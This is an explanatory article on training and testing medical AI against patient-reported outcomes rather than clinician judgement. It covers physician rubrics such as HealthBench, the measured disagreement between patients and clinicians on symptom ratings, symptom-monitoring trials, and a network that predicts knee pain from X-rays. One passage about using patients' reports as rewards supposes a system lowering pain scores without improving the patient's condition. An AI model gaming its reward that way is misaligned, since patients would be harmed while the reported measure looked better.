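# Training and Testing Medical AI on Patient-Reported Outcomes Instead of Clinician Judgement

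## What patients can report, and where it could replace a clinician's label

A patient-reported outcome (PRO) is a statement about a patient's health that comes directly from the patient, such as how much their knee hurts, how tired they are, or whether they can manage the stairs. Medical researchers have used standard questionnaires to collect PROs since the 1960s. Medical AI mostly learns from clinicians' judgement instead. A radiologist might mark a tumour, a doctor might enter a diagnosis, or a panel of physicians might pick the better of two answers. Developers train a model to agree with these judgements, then test it by counting how often it agrees.

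The alternative is to train and test on what patients report and what happens to their health later. This is probably an improvement for some purposes, but it would be a bad mistake for others, because patients cannot feel much of what happens in their bodies.

### From a ticked box to a score

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a patient-reported outcome (PRO) in its *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* as a report that comes directly from the patient, without interpretation by a clinician or anyone else. An interviewer may write down the patient's answer but may not edit it. The glossary uses a separate term, clinician-reported outcome, for a trained professional's interpretation of what they can observe, and states that such measures cannot directly assess symptoms known only to the patient, such as the intensity of pain. Many kinds of instrument can record a patient's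 own answer. FDA's *Principles for Selecting, Developing, Modifying, and Adapting Patient-Reported Outcome Instruments* (2022) lists diaries, simple rating scales for pain and long questionnaires on quality of life.

A patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) is a tested questionnaire that turns these statements into a score. The Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS) is a typical one, with 42 items in five subscales. One item in the pain subscale, which PhenX Toolkit's *Knee Injury and Osteoarthritis* reproduces in full, concerns the knee pain of the last week when "going up or down stairs". The patient ticks none, mild, moderate, severe or extreme, for 0 to 4 points. *An Investigation into the Effects of a Curcumin Extract (Curcugen®) on Osteoarthritis*, a trial with KOOS pain as its main outcome, spells out the rest of the arithmetic:

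pain score = 100 − 100 × (mean item score ÷ 4)

A score of 0 means extreme symptoms and 100 means none. Someone who scores 2 (moderate) on all nine items of the pain subscale has a pain score of 50. If their pain on stairs then eases from moderate to mild and nothing else changes, the score rises to about 53. Researchers judge whether a three-point change matters by using the minimal important difference, the smallest change in a PROM score that patients consider important.

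Questionnaires with fixed questions and answer options are rather rigid, and Terheyden, Pielka and colleagues (2025), in *A new generation of patient-reported outcome measures with large language models*, would like chatbots to ask more open-ended questions. They acknowledge, though, that the fixed format helps different groups of people understand a question in the same way, which makes scores comparable between patients and over time. Fixed answers also help with training, because someone has to turn an open-ended answer such as "my knee is a bit better" into a number before a model can be scored against it.

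A satisfaction rating records a patient's opinion of the care or answer they received. *What Are Patient-Reported Measures?*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), separates questionnaires about people's experience of healthcare services from PROMs, which ask about their health and quality of life. A patient can be very happy with their surgeon and still be unable to climb the stairs. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer collects satisfaction ratings, even when the question was medical. These ratings are quick and nearly free to collect, so it is tempting to treat them as if they measured someone's health.

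### What medical AI learns from now

A clinician label is a clinician's diagnosis, grade, choice or rating that developers use as the correct answer. It usually supplies the training signal, which is the quantity a model is trained to predict or increase. For images, a specialist grades each scan, and training adjusts the model until its output matches the grade. Developers can use diagnoses in health records the same way, and these cost less because doctors have already entered them for other reasons.

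Developers can also train a model to choose treatments. The model learns a policy, a rule that maps the facts about a patient to an action. The easy way to get one is to train the model to predict what doctors prescribed, but it then picks up the doctors' habits along with their insight. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a fixed right answer. The system takes actions and receives a reward, a number it tries to make as large as possible over time, so what it learns depends on where the reward comes from.

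Questions put to a chatbot rarely have a single correct answer either, so developers collect clinicians' preferences. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 medical questions with pairs of model answers from public datasets that already included users' preferences, and had physicians relabel each pair three times. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs. They agreed with the original users only 60 to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Lyu and colleagues attributed the gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences and used the physicians' majority label. That is reasonable, but the users were mostly members of the public choosing the answer they liked. Their votes are satisfaction ratings, so the mismatch isn't evidence of how well patients report their own pain.

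A rubric splits such a preference into criteria that a grader can check. The best-known set belongs to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not met. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

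Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain. A rubric might give 7 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for plain language, and subtract 6 for suggesting an antacid and rest. An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain language but also suggests an antacid and rest scores 7 + 3 − 6 = 4 of a possible 15 points, or 27%.

In November 2026, *InclusionMed* (2026) ran eight models through eight candidate tests and dropped HealthBench because its scores no longer separated the models well enough. It kept the successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases and again uses rubrics that physicians wrote for each case. Clinicians ask the questions in HealthBench Professional, so it is further from patients than the original was. GPT-5.4 beat human doctors on it even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's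 *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

Researchers first used rubrics to test models and soon began training on them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on 4,000 of the HealthBench conversations and testing on the other 1,000. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) uses the HealthBench-style score as the reward. Training on physician-edited rubrics raised the score of Lyu and colleagues' small model from 5.2% to 22.9% on the hard part of HealthBench. The method works by that measure, but physicians had shaped both the training rubrics and the test.

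OpenAI works on a much larger scale. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), it reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics. It also had physicians write answers to typical health questions, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI, and asked a separate panel of physicians to compare these with the models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher on every criterion. This is an impressive result, but patients had no part in it. HealthBench can't include patients' reports because its conversations are simulated, so there is no patient to contact a month later.

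### Where a patient's report can enter

Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding patient-reported outcomes at the heart of artificial intelligence health-care technologies*, describe three uses of PROs in medical AI: as inputs to a model, as the outputs it predicts, and as the outcomes researchers use to judge an intervention.

When a PRO is an input, the model receives the patient's answers alongside other data. In one example, a model used symptom reports from people on immune-checkpoint inhibitors, a type of cancer drug, to predict the drugs' side effects. The model learned from side effects that physicians had confirmed, so clinicians still decided what counted as the correct answer.

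A model can be trained to predict a patient-reported outcome (PRO). In an orthopaedic pilot, a model predicted whether a patient's scores on a short form of KOOS and two other measures would improve by at least the minimal important difference after a knee replacement. Someone considering surgery can then learn how similar patients rated their own outcomes. A PRO can also replace a clinician's grade as the label for an image. In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' knee pain from X-rays.

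A PRO can also be used to evaluate a model without being part of it. Cruz Rivera and colleagues cite MAPREHAB, a trial in people who have had hip or knee surgery. One group receives exercise plans that an AI-guided system tailors to their gait problems. The control group also has its gait tested but gets no personal plan, and the researchers compare changes in gait and quality of life. A very accurate model can still fail such a trial if nobody acts on its output or if the action does not help.

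AI models that take patient reports as input often predict patient-reported outcomes too. Wójcik, Dimitrova and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence to predict patient outcomes from patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 94 studies that fed patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs) into AI models. In 63 of them the model predicted a patient-reported outcome, and in 28 it predicted only outcomes that researchers had measured objectively.

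The framework leaves out a fourth use of patient-reported outcomes (PROs), as a reward. A system picks an exercise, a drug or a reply, the patient later reports how they are, and the report makes the system more or less likely to make the same choice again. The stakes are higher than with prediction because the system acts on the patient, and if it is rewarded for low pain scores, it may find ways to lower them without improving the patient's condition. The subject here is PROs as output, yardstick and reward, since in all three roles the patient's report replaces the label a clinician would usually provide.

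Measures of later health belong alongside PROs. In FDA terms, a clinical outcome describes how a person "feels, functions or survives", and patients are the main source only for feeling and for much of functioning. Registers and hospital records show deaths and hospital admissions. Function a year after an operation can be reported by the patient, by filling in KOOS again, or measured directly, by timing a short walk. All of these outcomes take time to observe. If a system chooses between two knee operations, its developers must wait a year to find out how the patient is walking by then. Developers in a hurry will use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the later one that matters more.

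### For and against the clinician as ground truth

Ground truth is the answer that developers treat as correct. Cruz Rivera and colleagues object that many AI systems use the clinician's opinion as ground truth, when they should use the patient's outcome. A model that learns from clinicians can repeat or amplify their biases. Scoring a model on its agreement with experts also cannot show that it is better than they are, because it is marked wrong whenever it is right and the experts are wrong.

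*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed about 61,000 physician judgements on whether an answer had met a criterion. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, and most cases had only two graders. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and excluding the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, so fuller cases might reduce disagreement a little. *GAPS* (2025) criticises the rubrics because people write and weight the points without a clear reason for ranking one above another, and nothing formally ties the points to the strength of the medical evidence.

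Disagreement alone is less damaging than it looks, because a majority vote among several physicians removes much of the scatter. But a vote can't remove a mistake that most of them share, and agreement statistics won't reveal it. Finding it takes a measurement from outside the panel. *GAPS* uses published guidelines for this. Patients are another source, and the obvious one for pain or fatigue.

One argument for keeping clinicians' labels is that patients cannot observe everything that matters to their health. Someone with a small tumour that causes no symptoms may score perfectly on every questionnaire, and a model trained only on such scores would treat their scan as normal. A patient can report that blood-pressure tablets make them dizzy, but not whether the dose is high enough to prevent a stroke in ten years' time, and a dose that is too low may well feel better. Infants and some people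 with cognitive impairment cannot report for themselves.

There are also practical objections. Large collections of PROs exist for only a few conditions, as Cruz Rivera and colleagues acknowledge, and the median sample size in the studies reviewed by Wójcik and colleagues was 1,022. A rubric can show within minutes which part of a chatbot's answer was wrong, whereas a pain score six weeks later is a single number that the chatbot's advice, physiotherapy and new shoes may all have affected.

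Whether a patient's report can replace a clinician's label depends largely on what the label is meant to measure. Patients are the better authority on how badly a knee hurts, and a clinician's grade is only a substitute for their report. But a patient's opinion on whether a cancer is present is worth little, so the clinician's label has to be checked against a biopsy or the later course of the disease. A lot of medicine falls between these two cases.

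Even where the patient is the right person to ask, the answers are noisy, and the people who feel worst may never send theirs in. Sicker patients also tend to get stronger treatments, which makes those treatments look harmful (confounding by indication). Patients who liked their care may report better health than they have.

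## Noise in patients' reports and bias in clinicians' labels

A majority vote can remove random error (noise) but not systematic error (bias) that the voters share. Roughly speaking, patients' reports of symptoms are noisy and clinicians' labels are biased, although clinicians are also noisier than one might expect and patients have biases too.

### Two ratings of one symptom

Most of the evidence comes from cancer trials, where clinicians have to grade the side effects of treatment. They use the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), a list of over 700 terms with grades from 0 (absent) through 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) and 3 (severe) to 5 (death). The patients' version, PRO-CTCAE, has 124 questions on 78 symptoms, according to *Application of a Bayesian graded response model to characterize areas of disagreement*. Some symptoms get several questions. For pain, patients rate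 how often they had it, how bad it was and how much it interfered with their lives.

Filis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity*, compared clinicians' CTCAE grades with patients' questionnaire answers for 1,566 women having chemotherapy. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa ranged from 0.04 for mouth soreness to 0.37 for diarrhoea. Clinicians graded fatigue lower than the patient did in 36 to 54% of cases, and pain lower in 23 to 38%, depending on the treatment and the time point.

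Some of this gap probably comes from the questions. Filis and colleagues had to match soreness in the mouth with a question about a dry mouth, so the worst figure means little. Patients also answered for the past week, while clinicians graded the whole treatment cycle of two or three weeks. Halfway through the three-weekly schedule, clinicians recorded nausea that the patient didn't report in 26% of cases, compared with 11% on the two-weekly schedule. Nausea tends to come soon after an infusion, so a patient might have had it in week one and truthfully answered "not at all" in week three. (The nausea figures seem to conflict with the paper's statement that clinicians graded higher than patients in under 5% of observations.) But clinicians still graded fatigue lower than patients did, even though the longer window gave them more chances to notice it.

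*Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* cites an analysis of three other trials with similar results. Physicians missed 41 to 74% of the symptoms that patients reported, and 13 to 50% of the severe ones.

*Patient‐reported symptom burden as a prognostic factor* describes an extreme case, a bowel cancer trial in which physicians recorded no significant symptoms in any patient at the start. Yet 55 of 137 patients (40%) reported at least one of eight symptoms "quite a bit" or "very much". The trial admitted only people whose side effects were grade 0 or 1, so a physician who wanted to enrol someone had a reason to grade low. A model trained on such grades would learn the effect of this entry rule as well as the patients' symptoms.

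Agreement can be much higher. In lung cancer, *A study demonstrating users’ preference for the adapted-REQUITE patient-reported outcome questionnaire* reports that patients and clinicians chose exactly the same grade in 70 to 84% of cases, depending on the symptom. But when patients answered PRO-CTCAE instead, 9.0% of their grades were severe or worse, compared with 1.8% on the adapted questionnaire. How biased clinicians appear therefore depends partly on the questionnaire.

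Clinicians also disagree with each other. In *Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data* (Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians independently graded the symptoms of each of 1,013 cancer patients on the same day. When the clinicians couldn't see patients' reports, reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients, was 0.80 for pain, 0.60 for fatigue and 0.47 for memory problems. Those figures are for the average of two clinicians' grades, but a training set usually has only one clinician's grade per patient. For a single grade, the standard conversion, r ÷ (2 − r), gives about 0.67, 0.42 and 0.30, which means more than half of the variation in one clinician's fatigue grades is noise.

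A randomly chosen half of the patients had clinicians who could see their questionnaire answers while grading. Reliability rose for 13 of 17 symptoms, reaching 0.64 for memory problems. This is encouraging but easy to overrate, because the two clinicians gave the same memory grade about as often as before (73% against 72%). They had fewer large disagreements and gave more patients a grade above zero, which raises reliability by increasing the variation between patients' grades. Clinicians who read the same answers will also tend to agree even if the answers are wrong.

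### Which rating predicts what happens next

To see who is right when patients and clinicians disagree, researchers have compared both ratings with later events. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, 163 people with lung cancer and their clinicians each graded six symptoms and the patient's physical capability at each visit. Sixty-seven patients died during the study. The risk of death was 6.4 times as high when clinicians judged that a patient could no longer work or carry on normal activity, but 1.4 times as high when patients judged this of themselves, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The gap was smaller for moderate fatigue (2.75 times for clinicians' ratings and 1.46 for patients'), and severe pain predicted death about equally well whoever reported it.

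Patients reported symptoms earlier and more often than clinicians did, and their reports matched a questionnaire on daily health more closely than the clinicians' grades did. Some of that match comes from the same patients having filled in the questionnaire.

Knowledge of the tumour may also partly explain why the clinicians' grades predicted death. The clinicians had presumably seen the scans and blood tests, and a doctor who knows that a cancer is spreading may take the patient's tiredness more seriously. That knowledge is useful in a model of survival, but it doesn't make the grade a better measure of how tired the patient is.

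Patients' reports have done better at predicting survival in larger samples. *Patient Self-Reports of Symptoms and Clinician Ratings* (Quinten, Maringwa and colleagues, 2011) pooled data from 2,279 patients in 14 trials. It used the C-index, which is roughly the chance that a model correctly picks which of two patients will die first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding patients' scores to clinicians' raised the C-index from 0.63 to 0.67 for fatigue and from 0.62 to 0.65 for nausea. Patients' reports had added nothing in the New York group, but with only 67 deaths, noise could easily have hidden a gain of this size. CancerWorld's *The patient’s voice may be one of oncology’s best prognostic tools* describes a still larger analysis, of 69 trials and 44,030 adults, in which people who reported better physical functioning lived longer.

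Patients may not know how to interpret some of the things they can see. *Linking Patient-Reported and Clinician-Assessed Wound Status via Chatbot-Based Digital Surveillance* (Su, Lin and Huang, 2026) studied 159 people in Taiwan who sent a chatbot daily photographs of their wounds and said whether they suspected infection. A surgeon decided which cases needed a call. Patients with chronic wounds had suspected infection in 95% of the photographs that the surgeon thought needed a call, but patients with new wounds had suspected it in only 53% (10 of 19). The surgeon also saw no need to call about 66 of the 76 photographs in which patients with new wounds suspected infection.

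Su and colleagues suggest that people with chronic wounds have learned what to look for. That's plausible, but the surgeon's dashboard held the patients' reports as well as their photographs, so some of the agreement may exist because the reports influenced the surgeon. The study also has no record of which wounds were infected, so it measures how well patients anticipate one surgeon's decision, which is still a clinician's label.

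### What goes wrong inside a patient's score

Some of the noise in a PROM comes from patients answering inconsistently. A patient whose knee hasn't changed may tick "moderate" on Monday and "severe" on Thursday. Researchers estimate this noise by giving the questionnaire twice over a period when they expect no change. Asking several questions reduces it, because errors on different questions partly cancel out.

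Recall also adds error. A patient rating last week's pain has to average seven days from memory, and a painful morning today can raise the rating for the whole week. Shorter recall periods reduce this problem but require more questionnaires, and a single day may not represent the week.

Response shift is a change in the standard a patient uses to rate their health. Suppose someone calls their fatigue severe before chemotherapy, feels much worse for several months, and then returns to exactly the old level. They may now call it mild, so their score improves even though their fatigue is the same as before. Researchers sometimes ask patients to rate their earlier state again by today's standard, but that reintroduces recall error. It's also debatable whether response shift is always an error. A person who has learned to live with a bad knee may really be better off, but a surgeon who wants to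 know whether the operation worked needs to separate that adaptation from a change in the knee itself.

Groups can also use a scale differently. Weinfurt and Reeve (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes*, point out that one patient's "2" may not mean the same as another's. Random differences of this kind add noise, but if speakers of one language consistently choose milder words for the same pain, the result is a bias against that group that a larger sample won't remove. Weinfurt and Reeve suggest that AI interviewers could talk with patients until both understand the question the same way. That might help, but researchers would have to check that the interviewer doesn't steer the answers.

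### What a model learns from each kind of error

Suppose a model learns to predict a patient's score from their scan and medical history by minimising squared error. It will learn the average score among patients with similar data. If the errors in the scores average out to zero within each such group, this is also the group's average true score. Random error of this kind therefore doesn't bias the predictions, but the model needs more examples to learn them accurately.

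Noise in patients' reports limits a model's measured performance. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points and the random error has an SD of 16.2. The variances are 400 and about 262, so reliability is 400 ÷ 662, or 0.60. Even a model that predicted every patient's true score exactly would explain only 60% of the variance in the reported scores, so a disappointing result may be due to error in the questionnaire.

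Bias is worse than noise because the model learns it. If clinicians always record fatigue three points too low, the model will predict it three points too low. A uniform error like this is easy to correct once someone finds it, but an error that affects only some patients changes who looks sickest and possibly who gets treated.

The trade-off has a simple formula. For the average of n independent scores,

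mean squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n

The table gives the mean squared error of an invented clinician score with a bias of 3 points and an SD of 5, and of an unbiased patient score with an SD of 16.2. The last column gives the error for a biased version of the patient score.

| Scores averaged | Clinician, bias 3 | Patient, no bias | Patient, bias 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0 | 262.4 | 266.4 |
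| 10 | 11.5 | 26.2 | 30.2 |
| 27 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 6.6 |

One clinician's grade is far more accurate than one patient report. Averaging reduces noise but not bias, so the clinician's mean squared error can never fall below 9, the square of the bias. Once 27 reports are averaged, the patient score is more accurate, even if the clinician's grades are averaged too. If developers have only one clinician's grade but many patient reports, the average of eight reports is more accurate than that grade.

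However, this conclusion is sensitive to bias in the patient score. If that bias is 2 points, the patient score needs 48 reports to be more accurate than the clinician score. If it is 3 points or more, no number of reports is enough, because the patient score is at least as biased as the clinician score and also noisier. The case for patients' reports therefore depends on their being less biased than clinicians' labels, which collecting more reports can't establish.

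The errors in the reports also have to be independent. Averaging 27 reports from one person won't remove that person's habit of ticking the milder box. If the errors in one patient's reports have a correlation of 0.1, the mean squared error stays above 26 no matter how many reports are averaged. Reports from different patients are safer, as long as the patients don't share the habit. A model trained on thousands of patients can therefore learn well from a questionnaire that is too noisy for assessing individual patients.

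Noise is also expensive in trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

If scores in each group have an SD of 16.2, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,030 patients per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 165. With the clinician score's SD of 5, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 100 per group. The clinician score's constant bias wouldn't affect the result, because it cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. It is a bigger problem if clinicians miss half of every symptom, because they would also miss half of the treatment's effect, and a 2-point difference would be measured as 1 point.

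Whether a 2-point difference is worth finding depends on the minimal important difference. Researchers often estimate this by asking patients how much better or worse they feel, then averaging the change in score among those who feel a little better. The minimal important difference varies with the questionnaire and the disease. For fatigue, *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Karsten, Gebert and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold equivalent to about 8 points out of 100.

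A large trial can easily detect an average change of 8 points, but one patient's reports can't reliably show a change that small. Each report has a random error of 16.2 points, so the difference between two reports has an error of about 23. A system that changed a patient's treatment after every 8-point drop would mostly be reacting to noise.

### Does acting on the reports help patients?

A noisy report can still be useful if it prompts a nurse to call the patient. Basch and colleagues tested this in 766 people having chemotherapy for advanced cancer, in a trial published in 2016 and 2017. As *Remote Oncology Care* describes it, one group received weekly emails asking about 12 common side effects, and a nurse was alerted when a patient reported one that was severe or sharply worse. The other group had usual care. Quality of life improved in 34% of the monitored patients and 18% of the others.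 Fewer monitored patients visited an emergency department (34% against 41%), and their median survival was longer (31.2 months against 26.0).

Five extra months of survival from a questionnaire would be more than many cancer drugs achieve. But the p-value was 0.04, so if monitoring had no effect on survival, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 25. All the patients also came from a single specialist centre. *The Effects of Patient-Reported Outcome Screening*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found the evidence too weak to conclude that monitoring extends life.

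The larger PRO-TECT trial was a better test, because survival was its main outcome. It covered 1,191 people with metastatic cancer at 52 US community practices, and researchers randomised whole practices to weekly monitoring or usual care. Monitoring didn't affect survival, according to The Hospitalist, but patients had better physical function and quality of life and spent less time in hospital. Basch (2022) reported in *Effect of Electronic Symptom Monitoring on Patient-Reported Outcomes* that the average gains at three months were small, about 2.5 points out of 100. A small average can include large gains for a few patients, and the odds of a meaningful improvement in physical function were 35% higher with monitoring.

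Monitored patients felt somewhat better in both trials but lived longer only in the first. The community practices in PRO-TECT may have responded to alerts less effectively than the specialist centre in the first trial, or treatment may have changed between the trials. The simpler explanation is that the first survival result was partly luck, and PRO-TECT deserves more weight on that question. Patients knew whether they were being monitored, which could have affected their questionnaire answers, but that less easily explains why monitored patients made fewer emergency visits.

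Karsten and colleagues' PRO B trial followed 909 women with metastatic breast cancer in Germany. After six months, fatigue was 5.4 points lower with weekly monitoring and alerts, which exceeds the minimal important difference of 3.3 points. Overall quality of life differed by 0.8 points, below the 2.9 points needed for an important difference. Staff contacted patients after 2,559 alerts, and almost half of those contacts needed no further action.

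The women filled in their first questionnaire after learning which group they were in, and the monitored group reported 2.6 points less fatigue before monitoring could have helped. A gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance in a trial this large. Some women may have reported less fatigue because they knew they would be monitored, or more because they were disappointed not to be. Karsten and colleagues adjusted for the starting scores, but that can't remove any such effect on the later answers. The remaining benefit is probably real, though perhaps smaller than 5.4 points.

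## Training a model to predict what patients report

The clearest example of a patient's score replacing a clinician's label is in knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually breaks down. Radiologists grade a knee X-ray from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, and a grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since some people with a grade of 0 are in a lot of pain and some with a grade of 4 have none.

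In the US, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the same damage hurt more. The other is that their knees have damage the grade doesn't capture. The second is plausible because the scale dates from the 1950s and its developers worked with white British populations. The distinction matters because surgery can help with a damaged knee but not with stress.

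### From an X-ray to a pain score

Pierson and colleagues trained their pain model, a neural network, to settle this question. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The data include an X-ray, a radiologist's grade and a KOOS pain score for each knee at up to five visits. After removing incomplete records, the team had 36,369 observations (one knee at one visit) from 4,172 people.

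They held back the data from 1,295 of these people, a total of 11,320 observations, and didn't analyse it until the network was final. They split the data by person rather than by X-ray, because a network tested on a knee from its training set could identify the knee and reproduce its memorised score.

The network received an X-ray of both knees and had to predict the pain score of one. It also had to predict 19 features that radiologists had graded in the same image, including the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. Training minimised

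(reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × (sum of squared errors on the 19 features)

where λ sets how much the features count. Pierson and colleagues added the features to guide the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image. Clinicians' labels therefore still helped with the training, but pain was the main target, and the error in predicting pain decided which version of the network they kept.

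On the held-out patients, the network's predictions explained 16% of the variance in reported pain (an R squared of 0.16), compared with 10% for the radiologist's grade. That is a clear improvement but still a weak prediction. Pain scores had an SD of 16.2 points, so guessing the average for every patient would give a typical error of about 16 points, and the network's typical error was about 15. No model could explain all the variance, because the questionnaire is noisy, but most of the unexplained variance probably comes from things that a single X-ray doesn't show.

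Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose prediction was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

### How much of the gap the X-ray accounts for

Weak predictions for individuals can still explain a difference between groups, because individual errors average out. Black patients in the held-out set scored 10.6 points worse on KOOS pain than the other patients, nearly all of whom were white. To see how much of this gap the X-rays could account for, Pierson and colleagues fitted the equation

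pain = a + b × (1 if Black, 0 if not) + c × severity

Without the severity term, b is the full gap of 10.6 points. With it, b is the gap between Black and non-Black patients whose knee disease is equally severe. They fitted the equation once using the radiologist's grade, converted to the KOOS scale, to measure severity, and once using the network's prediction. The gap fell to 9.7 points with the grade and to 6.1 with the prediction. The share of the gap accounted for is the fall divided by the original gap. Calculated from unrounded figures, it is 9% for the grade and 43% for the prediction.

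| Groups compared | Gap in pain | Gap after grade | Gap after network | Share, grade | Share, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The gap shrinks by c times the difference between the two groups' average severity. Since c was close to 1, the network must have rated Black patients' knees about 5 points worse on average, compared with only about 1 point worse by the grade.

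Pierson and colleagues then simulated a change in who qualifies for a knee replacement. They first counted a knee as eligible if its pain score was 86.1 or lower and its grade was 3 or 4. They then replaced the grade with the network's prediction, which they divided into five bands of the same sizes as the five grades so that the same number of knees counted as severe. The eligible share of Black patients' knees rose from 11% to 22%. This could matter in practice, because Black patients in the dataset had 0.78 times the odds of knee surgery and about twice the odds of taking opioids, compared with other patients.

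It is hard to infer numbers of operations from these percentages, though. Pierson and colleagues followed an established threshold in counting a score of 86.1 as severe pain. But a patient who ticks "mild" for five of the nine pain items and "none" for the other four scores 86.1, and few surgeons would replace that patient's knee. The simulation also leaves out everything else that surgeons and patients consider.

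### Is the pain in the knee?

Jure Leskovec, one of Pierson's co-authors, summed up the result for Stanford's AI institute, HAI: "The pain is in the knee." The network's only input was the X-ray, so whatever it used to predict pain must be in the image, though not necessarily in the knee's anatomy, because an X-ray also contains other information.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a 2024 example of this. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks on X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the networks' area under the curve (AUC) was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. For beer, the AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random person who avoids it above a random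 person who drinks it, so guessing would score 0.5.

A knee joint shows no sign of whether someone dislikes beans, so the networks had learned shortcuts, which are patterns that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no medical connection to it. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, identified one likely source. Their network could identify which clinical centre an X-ray came from with over 95% accuracy, and the centres' patients differed in their demographics and outcomes. If patients at one centre report more pain, a network can predict pain more accurately by recognising that centre's equipment.

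Shortcuts are also hard to remove. When the Dartmouth researchers stopped a network from using one, it learned another that it had previously ignored. The network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

The beer result shows that shortcuts exist in this dataset, but it doesn't show that the pain network relied on them. Unlike a taste for beer, pain can have a visible cause in the knee. The beer signal may also have come partly from the knee itself, since an X-ray contains information about a person's sex, age and weight, which are related to drinking. These traits are also related to pain, so the pain network could have used them too.

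Pierson and colleagues had already tested for several shortcuts. To test for site markers, they trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every site. R squared averaged 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the original network and 0.10 for the grade. The predictions accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Site markers therefore explain little of the result, because a network can't have learned the markers of a site that was missing from its training data. Sites can still share shortcuts, for example if several use the same make of X-ray machine.

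Body mass could also explain the network's predictions, because heavier people tend to have more knee pain and an X-ray probably shows their weight. But the network predicted pain better than the grade did within each of four bands of body mass index. Pierson and colleagues also controlled for age, sex, site, smoking, drinking, past knee injuries and several other factors together. The slope between predicted and reported pain fell from 0.94 to 0.77, so these factors explain only part of the signal. However, researchers can only control for measured factors, and the list didn't include depression or exercise.

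Pierson and colleagues looked for image artefacts by masking one patch of the X-ray at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. The most influential patches in their example lay around the joint of the correct knee. This suggests the model wasn't relying on stray labels at the edge of the film, but it rules out little else. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* points out that the refried-bean predictions also came with spurious heatmaps. An X-ray machine's characteristic texture covers the joint as well as the background, so the model could be relying on that texture even when the heatmap is centred on the joint.

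Race is the hardest shortcut to exclude. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that networks could identify patients' race from chest X-rays and other scans, and that body mass index didn't explain this ability. Pierson and colleagues showed that their network's predictions still tracked pain after they controlled for race, income and education, with a slope of 0.83, so the network was not detecting race alone.

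It doesn't rule out a network that detects race as well as damage. Suppose the network recognised Black patients and added 3 points of pain to each of their predictions. The slope c depends on how pain varies with the predictions within each group, so adding the same amount to every prediction in one group wouldn't change it. The unexplained gap would shrink by about 3 points, even though the network had found no additional damage in anyone's knee.

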